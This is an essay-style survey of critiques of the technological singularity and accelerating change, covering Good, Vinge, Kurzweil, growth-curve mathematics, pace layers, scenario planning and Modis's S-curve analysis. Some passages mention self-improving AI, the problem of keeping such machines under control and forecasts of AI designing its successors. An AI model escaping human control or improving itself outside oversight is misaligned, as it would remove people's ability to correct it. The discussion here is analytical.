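# Critiques of Runaway Technological Acceleration

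## What the acceleration story claims

Accelerating change is the claim that the rate of technological change keeps rising, so that each generation sees more new technology than the last and has less time to get used to it. Many writers who accept the claim expect the acceleration to end in a sudden break called the singularity, a supposed point at which technology changes so fast, or becomes so alien, that prediction fails. The idea started with mathematicians in the 1950s, spread through science fiction and futurist writing, and now appears in the business press. Kahn (2026) reported in *Welcome to the singularity*, a November article in Fortune, that Silicon Valley's leaders believe the turning point has already come, with AI driving change faster than people can keep up.

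Economists, philosophers, historians and statisticians have all found reasons to doubt the story of runaway technological acceleration, though they don't always address the same version of it. The word "singularity" has gained several meanings over seventy years, and many of the arguments for and against it apply to only one of them.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. The word entered discussion of technology through Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician and computer pioneer who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled one conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could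 not continue in their familiar form. The recollection is a single sentence in Ulam's words, with no argument, date or mention of intelligent machines. In *Can we survive technology*, a 1955 essay in Fortune, von Neumann himself wrote that the accelerating industrial revolution had run out of space. Industry had stayed safe as long as it had new territory to spread into, and none was left. He added that technological progress as such had met no such limit.

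In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that quotations sometimes omit.

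Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He guessed that it would contain a very large artificial neural network, made of simple connected units that learn from reward and correction. His guess about the design has proved more accurate than his date. His argument leaves open how much better each machine would be than the one before it, and how long each would take to build. He came closest to addressing this when he wrote that, if a machine of ordinary human ability were possible at all, one could probably get ultraintelligence for double the cost, but he gave no reason for that figure.

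Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the singularity its modern meaning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The intelligence could come from computers, from large networks together with their users, from very close links between a person and a machine, or from biology. Once minds greater than ours drive progress, he argued, progress goes much faster and produces still greater minds, and "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first, because they kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge considered superhuman intelligence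 essential to the singularity, whereas he read von Neumann as describing only normal progress. He also allowed that the singularity might not happen, and devoted a 2007 talk to that possibility. If it did not, he wrote in 1993, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) tied the idea to historical data and proposed a law that he applied to both biological evolution and technology. He argued that people use the best methods of one stage to create the next, so progress feeds on itself and grows exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more money and effort, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. Each method eventually reaches its limits, as he expected shrinking transistors to do by 2019,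 but then another takes over and growth continues.

Kurzweil's best evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He calculated that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. For technology in general, he relied on the shrinking gaps between milestones, from the first cells through the wheel to the World Wide Web, and concluded that the overall rate of progress doubles about every decade. From this he derived his most famous prediction, that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

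The 20,000 figure is calculated from the assumed doubling. If each decade is counted at the speed it reaches by its end, the century contains ten years at twice the speed of 2000, ten at four times, and so on up to ten at 1,024 times, for a total of 20,460 years of progress at the 2000 speed. If the speed instead doubles smoothly, the total is about 14,800. Neither total is extra evidence for the doubling, because both are calculated by assuming it.

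Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, expected growth to look "essentially vertical" before the middle of the century, with people and their technology merging. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay from the University of Southern California, quotes his two best-known forecasts, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do" and that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with AI. His views have changed little since. In a Hungarian news item of September 2026, ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, he keeps to 2029 and to a merger less than two decades away, though he now predicts a millionfold gain in intelligence. Two months later, in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he still said that human thought "will expand exponentially".

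### Three claims under one name

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, found "singularity" used for nine different things, including a shift to a new form of social organization, a crisis brought on by too much complexity, and the moment when growth starts to slow. He thought most uses fell into three groups: accelerating change; the intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI; and the prediction horizon, a date beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future. None of the three implies the others, though popular accounts treat them as if they did.

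As an example of accelerating change, suppose technology had doubled in power every ten years since 1800 and went on doing so forever. Every decade would add more than the one before, but there would be no jump anywhere, and the future level of technology would be very easy to forecast. Kurzweil needs this predictability because he gets his dates by extending a curve. For the same reason, he disagrees with Vinge about the wall and maintains that people have "sufficient powers of abstraction to make meaningful statements" about life after the singularity.

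An intelligence explosion would be an acceleration once it started, but it doesn't require any acceleration beforehand. Good's argument does not mention any historical trend, so if it works at all, it works just as well after five centuries of slow progress. Machines could even overtake people suddenly without accelerating at any stage. Sandberg formalizes a sketch by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which human intelligence stays fixed and machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year. The machines remain far behind people for a long time. Then they cross the rather narrow band between an ordinary person and a brilliant one and soon surpass everybody, which observers would experience as an explosion.

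Prediction can also fail without any progress, as in Hamacher's market model, one of those in Sandberg's survey. In this model, supply and demand repeatedly reset a price. For some supply and demand curves the series of prices is chaotic, so a tiny error about today's price grows until the forecast is worthless.

A chart of inventions per century, or of computing speed per dollar, is evidence about accelerating change. Sandberg thinks such data probably cannot support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. Showing that the historical curve is bending or still rising does not settle whether Good's intelligence explosion or Vinge's prediction horizon will occur.

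### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

"Accelerating" is ambiguous, and three standard growth curves help clarify its meaning. In each equation below, x is the quantity that grows, x₀ is its starting value, and t is time.

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. With growth rate g,

dx/dt = gx, which gives x(t) = x₀e^(gt).

The doubling time is about 0.69/g, and it never changes.

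Hyperbolic growth is growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. In the simplest case the speed of growth is proportional to the square of the quantity:

dx/dt = ax², which gives x(t) = x₀/(1 − ax₀t).

Each doubling now takes half as long as the previous one. If the first takes ten years, the next takes five, then two and a half, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. The formula reaches infinity at t = 1/(ax₀).

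Logistic growth, or the S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling K:

dx/dt = bx(1 − x/K), which gives x(t) = K/(1 + (K/x₀ − 1)e^(−bt)).

While x is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and has little effect on growth. As x nears K, the term shrinks toward zero and growth stops.

The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and reaches 2 in year 10 under all three rules. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

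| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.83 | 4 | 2.73 |
| 19 | 3.73 | 20 | 3.42 |
| 20 | 4 | infinite | 3.60 |
| 40 | 16 | no meaningful value | 7.40 |
| 100 | 1,024 | no meaningful value | 9.97 |

Only the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, while the exponential gets very large but always stays finite. For the first ten years, though, the columns are so close that ordinary measurement error could hide the difference.

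Sandberg works with a more general equation, dx/dt = gx^φ, in which the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge (x) speeds up the discovery of more. Growth is exponential if φ is 1 and slower than exponential if φ is below 1. If φ is even slightly above 1, x reaches infinity at a finite date. That date is very sensitive to φ, so deriving a date for the singularity from such a model requires a fairly precise value of φ. For example, if x starts at 1 and g is 0.05, x reaches infinity in year 20 if φ is 2, in year 200 if φ is 1.1, and never if φ is 1.

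The objection that nothing real becomes infinite is not enough to dismiss the acceleration story. Sandberg points out that the equations of gravity also contain singularities, and physicists take them as a sign that the theory stops applying at that point, not that it was wrong everywhere else. A hyperbola might likewise describe growth well for decades before something interrupts it. The objection also doesn't apply to Kurzweil, whose predicted growth rates rise over time but stay finite. He says outright that the singularity involves no mathematical break and would look like one only to people who had not merged with their machines.

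Many exponentials are too slow to produce the jump that people have in mind. The philosopher David Thorstad notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms, because it adds more units each year while its percentage growth rate stays constant. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most writers on the intelligence explosion therefore assume something faster. In a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Even very good evidence that technology has grown exponentially is not evidence for hyperbolic growth.

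### What the critics dispute

The critics' core thesis is that past acceleration is a weak basis for long-range plans. Extending almost any smooth curve by a year gives a roughly correct forecast, but a plan for 2045 or 2100 depends on the curve keeping its shape until then, and the record so far may fit several shapes equally well. In the table, someone who knew only the first ten years could not tell whether the quantity was headed for 10, 1,024 or infinity. The thesis is an argument against preparing for a rupture on a fixed date extrapolated from a trend line, and equally against giving up on long-term planning on the assumption that everything will be unrecognizable by then.

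It does not follow that progress is slow or that AI is weak. Thorstad grants, at least for the sake of argument, that artificial agents may approach human intelligence. He disputes that their intelligence will then keep growing at an accelerating rate through several further orders of magnitude. He does not call this growth physically impossible, but he argues that its defenders need strong reasons for it and have not given them. Some critics go much further. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book that October with the remark that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away. This is a forecast about AI, and it could be completely wrong without refuting the thesis about planning. The thesis also allows for planning on better grounds. If researchers could show directly that AI systems speed up their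 own development, and by how much, a planner could use that result without any theory about the history of technology.

The evidence comes from people who rarely read one another. Philosophers have argued over whether rapid change rules out long-term thinking and whether self-improving machines would improve quickly. Statisticians have tried to tell exponentials from S-curves, and in 1960 one group fitted world population to a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2026. Others have dated the major milestones of history and measured the gaps between them. Economists track research productivity, the progress made per unit of research effort, and build growth models around it. AI companies and outside evaluators have begun to measure how much AI contributes to AI research, while surveys track its diffusion, or spread into ordinary use, through workplaces. Enough forecasts from both enthusiasts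 and critics have now come due that their accuracy can be checked.

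## Does rapid change make long-term thinking impossible?

The Long Now Foundation, an American organization that promotes thinking in centuries and millennia, keeps meeting the singularity as an excuse. When it introduced Sterling's *The Singularity* (2004), a talk by the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling, it explained why many people refuse to think that far ahead. They expect technology to make the world unrecognizable within a few years, so long-term thinking "must be either impossible or irrelevant". The reasoning has four steps:

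1. Technology keeps accelerating.
2. Past some date, the acceleration makes the world unpredictable.
3. Nobody can plan for what nobody can predict.
4. So thinking beyond that date is impossible or irrelevant.

In this argument, "singularity" means a prediction horizon, a point beyond which people cannot predict the future. Acceleration alone does not produce one. Long-term thinking being impossible is also different from its being irrelevant. It is impossible if nobody can tell a good plan from a bad one, and irrelevant if nothing people do now will make any difference after the singularity.

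The critics dispute different steps of the argument. Sterling doubts that technology accelerates across the board or that a break would be as total as believers expect. The sociologist Judy Wajcman questions whether life is speeding up uniformly. Stewart Brand, a co-founder of the foundation, thinks the slow parts of society would contain most of the disruption. Vinge accepts the whole argument if a singularity happens, but points out that it may not. These writers pay the least attention to the third step, although people who plan under uncertainty professionally routinely reject it.

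### Haste before the event

In *The Singularity*, a chapter of his book *The Clock of the Long Now*, Brand (1999) focused less on whether the singularity would happen than on how expecting it affects people. By then some enthusiasts had agreed on a date, about 2035, but disagreed about whether the cause would be self-improving machines, self-replicating nanomachines, or several technologies speeding one another up. Brand didn't need to choose, because in his view "the mere prospect of a technological Singularity changes behavior". People had begun to talk about the near future in months instead of years, and about the distant future in years instead of decades or centuries. They treated anything decades away as unknowable rather than merely unknown, so they saw no point in investigating it. Under these conditions, people praise as decisive the haste they would once have called reckless.

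Brand gives no survey or other data for any of this, only a reproduction of a slide that Tom McKendree of Hughes Aircraft prepared in 1994. The slide shows each new technology giving way to a more powerful one after a shorter interval, and people used it in discussions about military contracting. It is good evidence that the idea had reached the defense industry, but not that anyone there shortened their plans. They may well have been using the slide to make long-term plans.

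He also expected the acceleration to divide society. People at the leading edge of technology would still understand the world, while everyone else would feel its pull without seeing where it led. On this view the horizon has no single date, because how far ahead people can see depends on how close they are to the technology. Brand found the prospect frightening, but he assumed that humanity would somehow avoid it. He took the singularity as a reason to start planning, because he thought one way to avoid it was to give early warning and "begin to build in correctives".

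### Fast and slow parts of society

Sterling observed that by 2004 computer networks had accelerated wildly but water networks had not, and there was a shortage of water. A curve of computing power describes only computing, so an engineer who lays water mains to last sixty years needs forecasts of rainfall, population and the life of the pipes.

Brand had already generalized this idea in the Long Now Foundation's *Pace Layers*, a chapter from the same 1999 book. He divides civilization into six layers, from fastest to slowest: fashion and art, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture, and nature. He took the model from ecology. In a conifer forest, a needle changes within a year, the crown of a tree over several years, a stand of trees over a couple of centuries, and the forest over a thousand years. The fast parts respond to a shock while the slow parts continue much as before. New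 ideas move down from the fast layers, and the slow layers limit what the fast ones can do.

Long-term planning mostly concerns the slower layers. Brand notes that transport and communication systems pay back too slowly for ordinary investors, so governments support them with guaranteed bonds or monopolies. Education and science also take a long time to produce benefits, and he argues that impatient societies will lose out to more patient ones. He thinks we needn't fear that runaway feedback loops "such as the Singularity" will crash the whole system, because society can usually isolate and absorb the disruption.

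This is hard to reconcile with his other chapter, which calls the singularity a frightening prospect, and much depends on the word "usually". Brand warns that if governments let commerce push nature at a commercial pace, forests, fisheries and aquifers disappear, so fast layers can destroy slow ones. *When a sector goes too fast, it loses support* (2026), a July post that applies the layers to AI, also describes friction between neighboring layers. This friction slows the upper layer and speeds up the lower one, so a planner who works in a slow layer can't assume that it will stay slow.

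Nobody has measured the layers either. Brand joked to an audience that his diagram was "a data free document", according to The Interval's *Pace Layers Thinking*. In a later essay, *Pace Layers*, Sterling admits that the scheme is unscientific and impossible to falsify, but says he uses it anyway because the results are plausible. He also changes Brand's order, moving infrastructure below governance because bureaucracies and oil pipelines outlast elected governments.

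A bigger problem for Brand's reassurance is that Sterling counts AI and singularities among changes in nature, the bottom layer, and thinks change mostly travels upward. If superhuman AI belongs at the bottom, no slower layer lies beneath it to absorb the shock. We can use pace layers to ask which parts of the world a plan depends on, but not to determine whether those parts would remain stable.

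The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa, in *What Is Social Acceleration?*, separates three kinds of acceleration that people tend to confuse. Technical acceleration makes machines, transport and communication faster. The acceleration of social change means that jobs, families and habits change more often. The acceleration of the pace of life means that people fit more activities into a day. Technical acceleration by itself should make life more leisurely, because each task takes less time, but people can still end up busier if they do more tasks. In Rosa's example, if an e-mail takes half as long to write as a letter, but people write four times as many, they spend twice as long on correspondence.

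He also notes that when fast and slow processes have to work together, the slow one repeatedly holds up the fast one. This bottleneck limits the speed of the whole process, however fast the other steps become. But Rosa does not side with Sterling. After listing five kinds of inertia, from the growth rate of trees to traffic jams, he concludes that none of them amounts to a countertrend equal to acceleration. He also warns against declaring any limit absolute. Early railway passengers often became ill from the rush of impressions and believed they had reached the limit of what a body could stand, but people now think of trains as a slow and peaceful way to travel.

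Wajcman has checked such theories against data on how people spend their time. In *Life in the fast lane?* (2008), she found that the effect of devices such as the mobile phone is "not simply one of acceleration". Mullan and Wajcman, in *Work extension and mobile devices*, later compared British time-use surveys from 2000 and 2015 to see whether mobile technology had spread paid work into the rest of people's lives. It had, but only slightly. People also feel time pressure differently, as a Times Higher Education review of her work stressed. All this concerns daily life, and invention could be advancing rapidly while mealtimes and working hours hardly changed. The findings count against inferring a general speed-up from the speed of gadgets, or rapid invention from the feeling of being rushed.

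### How much would a break hide?

Sterling called the singularity "an end-of-history notion" and thought it was showing its age, as such notions do. One of his reasons was that the world of 2004 was still intelligible. This reason was weak even then, because Vinge had said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005.

His complaint about definitions has held up better. He said that proponents invoke the "magic term" intelligence without defining it, and that anyone who does this can easily divide by zero and reach infinite speed. The hyperbolic formula does divide by zero, because its denominator shrinks to zero on the date of the supposed singularity. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to intelligence only if intelligence is measurable and grows at a rate proportional to its own square, which no one has shown. Much of Vinge's case survives this objection,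 because his wall doesn't require intelligence to become infinite. Machines that were merely much better than people at science and strategy could be very hard to predict.

Sterling also looked for earlier events that resembled a singularity and picked the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses. LSD felt world-changing, but by 2004 it was mostly gone. The bomb really was sudden and world-changing, and at first it seemed to promise a new era, but then it blended in with the world's other tools and problems.

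The bomb is a less comforting precedent than Sterling suggests. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described the years from 1970 to 1990 as a narrow passage in which governments might have used tens of thousands of nuclear weapons within days. People can look back on how well society absorbed the bomb because that war didn't happen. Also, none of Sterling's three precedents could improve itself. Viruses copy themselves, but a copy is no better at designing viruses than the original.

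If some kind of singularity came, Sterling expected the people living in it to find most things banal. He expected several singularities, messy and on different schedules. This would matter to planners because if biology became unpredictable in one decade and computing in another, each plan would lose only the forecasts it took from those fields, and people could adjust in between. But Sterling's view is a guess, and it fits badly with Vinge's version, in which superhuman minds drive progress as a whole.

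Prediction can also get gradually worse, without any break. The German philosopher Hermann Lübbe, whose idea Rosa takes up, defines the present as the period over which past experience remains a reliable guide to what will happen. When skills, customs and institutions go out of date faster, this period shrinks. Lübbe calls this the contraction of the present. A parent's career advice, for example, might once have held good for forty years and now hold for ten. This contraction would make the third step of the argument more plausible, since planners rely on experience.

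Nobody can say how fast the present is shrinking, if it is shrinking at all. Rosa quotes a popular comparison in which radio took 38 years to reach 50 million listeners, television took 13 years to reach as many viewers, and the internet took barely 4 to reach 50 million connections. But he regards the claim that society is changing at unprecedented speed as unproven, because sociologists have never agreed on what counts as social change or which innovations are fundamental.

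Rosa argues that long-range planning helped to cause the acceleration. In modern societies, he says, law, political procedure, working hours and career paths stayed stable, which made it rational to plan and invest for the long term. Those investments then sped up production, science and technology. If he is right, a society that gave up on long-term commitments because of rapid change would undermine the change as well. He fears that something like this has begun, because acceleration is now wearing away the institutions that made it possible.

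### Planning without a single forecast

Vinge, who did much to popularize the singularity, told a Long Now audience in 2007 that events after it are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". He said this makes long-term thinking impractical, almost by definition, in a future that contains a singularity. He still considered one the most likely outcome, barring catastrophe, but said that if it did not happen, planning beyond the next fifty years could have great practical importance.

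Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a plan is worth 100 if there is no singularity and nothing if there is one. Someone who puts the chance of a singularity at 70 percent should value the plan at 30 and carry it out if it costs less. The argument for giving up works only if a singularity is almost certain or the plan was barely worth its cost to begin with.

Vinge then described a possible future without a singularity, in which programmers never learn to exploit ever more powerful hardware. Large automation projects fail spectacularly, demand for better chips disappears, and progress stalls even though engineers may have hit no physical limit. By 2040, old computer enthusiasts are asking why the singularity never happened. Vinge saw three possibilities after this "Age of Failed Dreams". The nuclear standoff of the Cold War might return. In a Golden Age, population would decline peacefully,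 everyone would live well, and civilization would have thousands of years to learn from gentle experiments on itself. In the Wheel of Time, disasters would repeatedly set civilization back, and it would recover each time. Vinge feared that the Wheel of Time was much more plausible than the Golden Age.

Vinge used scenario planning, which means describing several quite different futures and working out what would help in each, without having to decide which is coming. He recommended research into longer healthy lives, which he thought would help in most of his scenarios, partly because people who expect to be around in 500 years care more about what the world will be like then. He also wanted self-sufficient settlements in space. He argued that we have only one history to learn from, and that separate settlements would let humanity compare many. He wanted space programs to start by cutting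 the cost of reaching orbit, then $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram, by at least a factor of ten. Even a reader who doubts both proposals can accept that he arrived at them sensibly.

Planners can also use scenarios to decide what to watch for. One of Vinge's signs of the Age of Failed Dreams was that creating software would remain the work of software engineers. In a lecture published in May in *Import AI 458*, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reported that Claude, the company's AI model, now writes most of the company's code, and that some of his colleagues no longer write any. By Vinge's test, the Age of Failed Dreams has become less likely since 2007, and planners using his scenarios should give it less weight.

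Robust decision-making, a method associated with the American policy research institute RAND, makes the comparison more systematic. Analysts test each candidate plan against many futures and look for one that does tolerably well in all of them, even if another plan would do better in the most likely future. They often measure a plan's regret, which is the difference between how well it performs in a given future and how well the best plan for that future would have performed.

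Suppose a town must plan its water supply for the next fifty years. A large dam costs $100 million and would cover any likely demand. A small dam costs $60 million, and the town could raise its wall later for another $50 million. The town could also build nothing and ration water in dry years. Demand may stay flat, it may double, or a technological breakthrough may make fresh water extremely cheap after twenty years, leaving a dam with no further use. The figures in the table are invented. They combine construction costs and losses from water shortages, in millions of dollars at present value, and the regret is in brackets.

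| Plan | Demand stays flat | Demand doubles | Technological break | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large dam | 100 (50) | 100 (0) | 100 (60) | 60 |
| Small dam, raised if demand doubles | 60 (10) | 110 (10) | 60 (20) | 20 |
| No dam | 50 (0) | 220 (120) | 40 (0) | 120 |

The small dam isn't the cheapest plan in any of the three futures, so a town that planned for a single forecast would never build it. But it is never more than $20 million worse than the best plan, while the large dam can be $60 million worse and building nothing can be $120 million worse. If the town is willing to use rough odds, the small dam has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance that demand doubles is between about 15 and 80 percent. This holds however the remaining probability divides between flat demand and a break, so the town can choose the small dam even if it is very unsure about the singularity.

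The method depends on analysts thinking of the right futures. A future they leave out has no influence on the choice, and adding a single far-fetched one can change which plan has the smallest maximum regret. An unimaginable break is even harder to plan for, because nobody could estimate what a dam would be worth afterwards. But that ignorance doesn't favor any of the three plans, including building nothing, and the town can still compare how they perform before a break and in futures without one. Unpredictability makes planning harder and less precise, but it would make planning impossible only if it covered everything that matters to the decision, starting now.

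### What a real chance of a break changes

The town shouldn't ignore the possibility of a break either. Suppose its planners think that, without a break, demand has an 85 percent chance of doubling and a 15 percent chance of staying flat. If a break were impossible, the large dam would have the lowest expected cost. The small dam becomes the better choice once the chance of a break passes about 6 percent, and the town should build nothing only if that chance is above about 82 percent. Between those two figures, the town should still build, but the prospect of a singularity is a good reason to choose something smaller and easier to alter.

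The objection gets stronger for more distant projects. If a break has a constant chance of about 3.4 percent a year, the chance of one within twenty years is half. A benefit that a break would wipe out keeps half its expected value at twenty years, a quarter at forty, and about 3 percent at a hundred. On those odds, much of the work that the Long Now Foundation cares about would be hard to justify by its distant benefits alone. But a constant yearly risk is a strong assumption. If there is instead a 50 percent chance that a singularity is possible at all, a long-lived project keeps at least half its expected value, no matter how distant its benefits are.

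Clark thinks the chance is high and the time is short. In the same lecture he said he believed that an AI system able to develop its own successor could arrive within two years, and he told his audience to start planning for it. He reasons that AI performance has grown fairly predictably with computing power and data, and that companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on more computing. He is extrapolating, though from a much more specific trend than Kurzweil's. Measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research test his forecast better than any argument about planning.

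Clark dates his predictions to the month, and the last is for December 2028, when he expects AI systems to design their successors autonomously. This is a good example of what Brand meant by a shortened horizon. Yet Clark wants more preparation, and others who expect AI to change a great deal want people to look further ahead. Imagining the Digital Future's *The task before us is not to outrun AI* (2026), for instance, calls for people to widen their time horizon because of AI. Brand was probably right that the prospect of a singularity changes behavior, but it doesn't change everyone's behavior in the same way.

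Sterling mocked people who had stopped trying, who saw no reason to motivate voters or raise funds because a smooth line on a graph showed that everyone would soon be superhuman. But he took the danger seriously. He worried about the industrialization of human thought, sympathized with those who wanted to give up certain technologies, and spent part of his talk on how a society might slow one down. It could give its highest scientific honors for restraint, such as a kind of Nobel Prize for relinquishment. Commercialization could destroy the prestige of science by turning scientists into hired hands, though he thought that would still be dangerous. Or a world government might use intense surveillance to suppress a new technology after it had leveled a few cities. Clark also thinks a slowdown would probably be good if countries could coordinate one, but he sees companies and governments locked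 in competition.

The town in the example can only adapt to a break, but governments and AI companies may be able to delay one or make it less dangerous. A higher chance of a break makes some long-range plans more valuable to them, because an agreement to slow down, or a way to keep control of self-improving machines, has to be ready before the break.

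## Telling an exponential from an S-curve

Plans like these depend on how soon a break might come, and people who predict a date usually do so by extrapolating an exponential trend. The most common technical objection is that early data aren't enough to distinguish an exponential from the start of an S-curve.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, has spent much of his career fitting S-curves to data. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argued that natural growth always eventually follows an S-curve, and that Kurzweil's trends have much less room left to grow than Kurzweil thinks. He also made forecasts with numbers and dates, so we can check whether S-curves predict better than exponentials.

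### The gap between the curves

Let m be the year in which an S-curve reaches half its ceiling K. The logistic formula from the opening section can then be written as

x(t) = K/(1 + e^(−b(t − m))).

Long before year m, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters. The curve is then almost identical to a plain exponential, which we can call the matching exponential:

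y(t) = Ke^(b(t − m)).

If u stands for e^(b(t − m)), the matching exponential is Ku and the S-curve is Ku/(1 + u), so the exponential is higher by a fraction u of the S-curve's height. When the S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, p = u/(1 + u), so the gap as a fraction of the S-curve's height is u = p/(1 − p).

| Share of the ceiling reached | Exponential is too high by | Ceiling as a multiple of the present level |
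|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100 |
| 5% | 5% | 20 |
| 10% | 11% | 10 |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7 |
| 20% | 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 |

Modis prints a longer version of this table. He describes the gap as a fraction of the ceiling, but his figures are fractions of the S-curve's current height. The gap at 13 percent is only about 2 percent of the ceiling.

The gap doubles whenever the matching exponential doubles, so it stays tiny for a long time and then widens quickly. For a technology that doubles every two years, the gap grows from 15 to 100 percent in about five and a half years.

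In practice the warning is even shorter, because nobody knows the matching exponential in advance. A forecaster has to fit an exponential to the data, and one that grows a little more slowly can hide the bend. The table of three growth curves in the opening section shows this. By year 10 the logistic curve has reached 20 percent of its ceiling, so its matching exponential, which doubles every 8.5 years, would be 25 percent too high. The exponential in the table doubles every ten years instead, which puts it within about 1 percent of the logistic curve in year 5 and equal to it in year 10.

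Modis found the same thing in the total amount of oil the United States had produced since 1859. An exponential fitted the figures about as well as an S-curve did for the first 92 years, until 1951, when the total had reached about 20 percent of its final value on his S-curve.

Kurzweil supports his exponentials with high values of R², which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006), a review of Kurzweil's book, objects that a steep line and a nearly flat one correlate perfectly, although neither usefully describes the other. Modis prefers chi-square, which adds up the squared distances between the curve and the data, each scaled by the uncertainty of that point. This is a better test of fit, but it can't distinguish two curves that differ by less than the errors in the data.

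### The "knee" of an exponential

An exponential has no stage at which its growth turns explosive, because any stretch of it is a scaled copy of any other stretch of the same length. Kurzweil calls this supposed stage the "knee" of the curve and thinks we are roughly there now.

The knee comes from the scale of the chart. Suppose the vertical axis ends at the latest value and the curve seems to take off at a tenth of that height. An exponential needs about 3.3 doublings to grow tenfold, so the knee always appears about 3.3 doublings before the right-hand edge. If the quantity doubles every two years, a chart drawn in 1990 has its knee in 1983 and one drawn in 2020 has it in 2013. Modis plotted one exponential on four vertical scales and moved the knee from time 70 to time 7. A blog post, *singularity is near* (2005), had already concluded that people will always think the knee has only just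 happened. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is a straight line with no knee.

The writer Kevin Kelly called the singularity "a traveling mirage that moves along with us" in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that if the singularity is the point where an exponential curve looks vertical, it will always be close to the date the chart ends on. On a chart drawn ten years later, the same point will look flat and a later one will look vertical.

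In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but said that it becomes explosive once it reaches "transformative levels". When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 20 million nodes. The curve had the same shape, but the effect on the world was far greater.

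This is a good reply, but it changes the argument by making the threshold depend on facts about the world, such as how many people a network needs before shops and newspapers move onto it. A chart of node numbers doesn't contain those facts, so anyone who says we have reached the knee needs evidence about what the next few doublings would make possible.

### No singular point

Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten made a related point in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He observed that an exponential never reaches infinity and so has no singular point, and that even growth somewhat faster than exponential need not produce one.

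Felten added that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disputed this in the comments. He said that almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially over long periods, and that population growth rose from about 0.001 percent to 1 percent a year. He agreed that growth rates can't rise forever, but he asked whether growth could still reach 10 or 100 percent a year. Most people would call that a singularity, even though no quantity becomes infinite. Felten's mathematics doesn't rule out such growth.

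In a second post for CITP, Felten argued, like Thorstad, that exponential growth need not feel like an explosion. Computing power has grown about ten-billion-fold, but he thought this had not fundamentally changed human existence, because each doubling does less than the last for things people value, such as health.

Felten's main example was chess. Computer hardware and chess algorithms both improved exponentially for over thirty years, while the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in nearly a straight line. If designing better machines is like playing chess, a self-improving machine's intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly. Felten found this plausible but said nobody can know for sure.

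The straight line depends on the choice of scale, just as the knee does. A player rated 100 Elo points above another has a 64 percent chance of winning, so every extra 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8. A steady rise in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chess programs improved linearly in Elo and exponentially in those odds, and both scales are reasonable. Skill at designing machines has no agreed scale.

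### How much growth remains

Modis knew that the knee was an artifact, but he defined it anyway so that he could estimate how far Kurzweil's trends had left to run. He took it to be the moment when a trend that still looks exponential begins to have a very serious effect on society. He argued that this can't come later than about 13 percent of the ceiling, because by then the gap between the exponential and the S-curve is 15 percent and most people would notice it. He also argued that it can't come much earlier than 10 percent, because growth below that level could still fail, like a seedling that a rabbit can eat.

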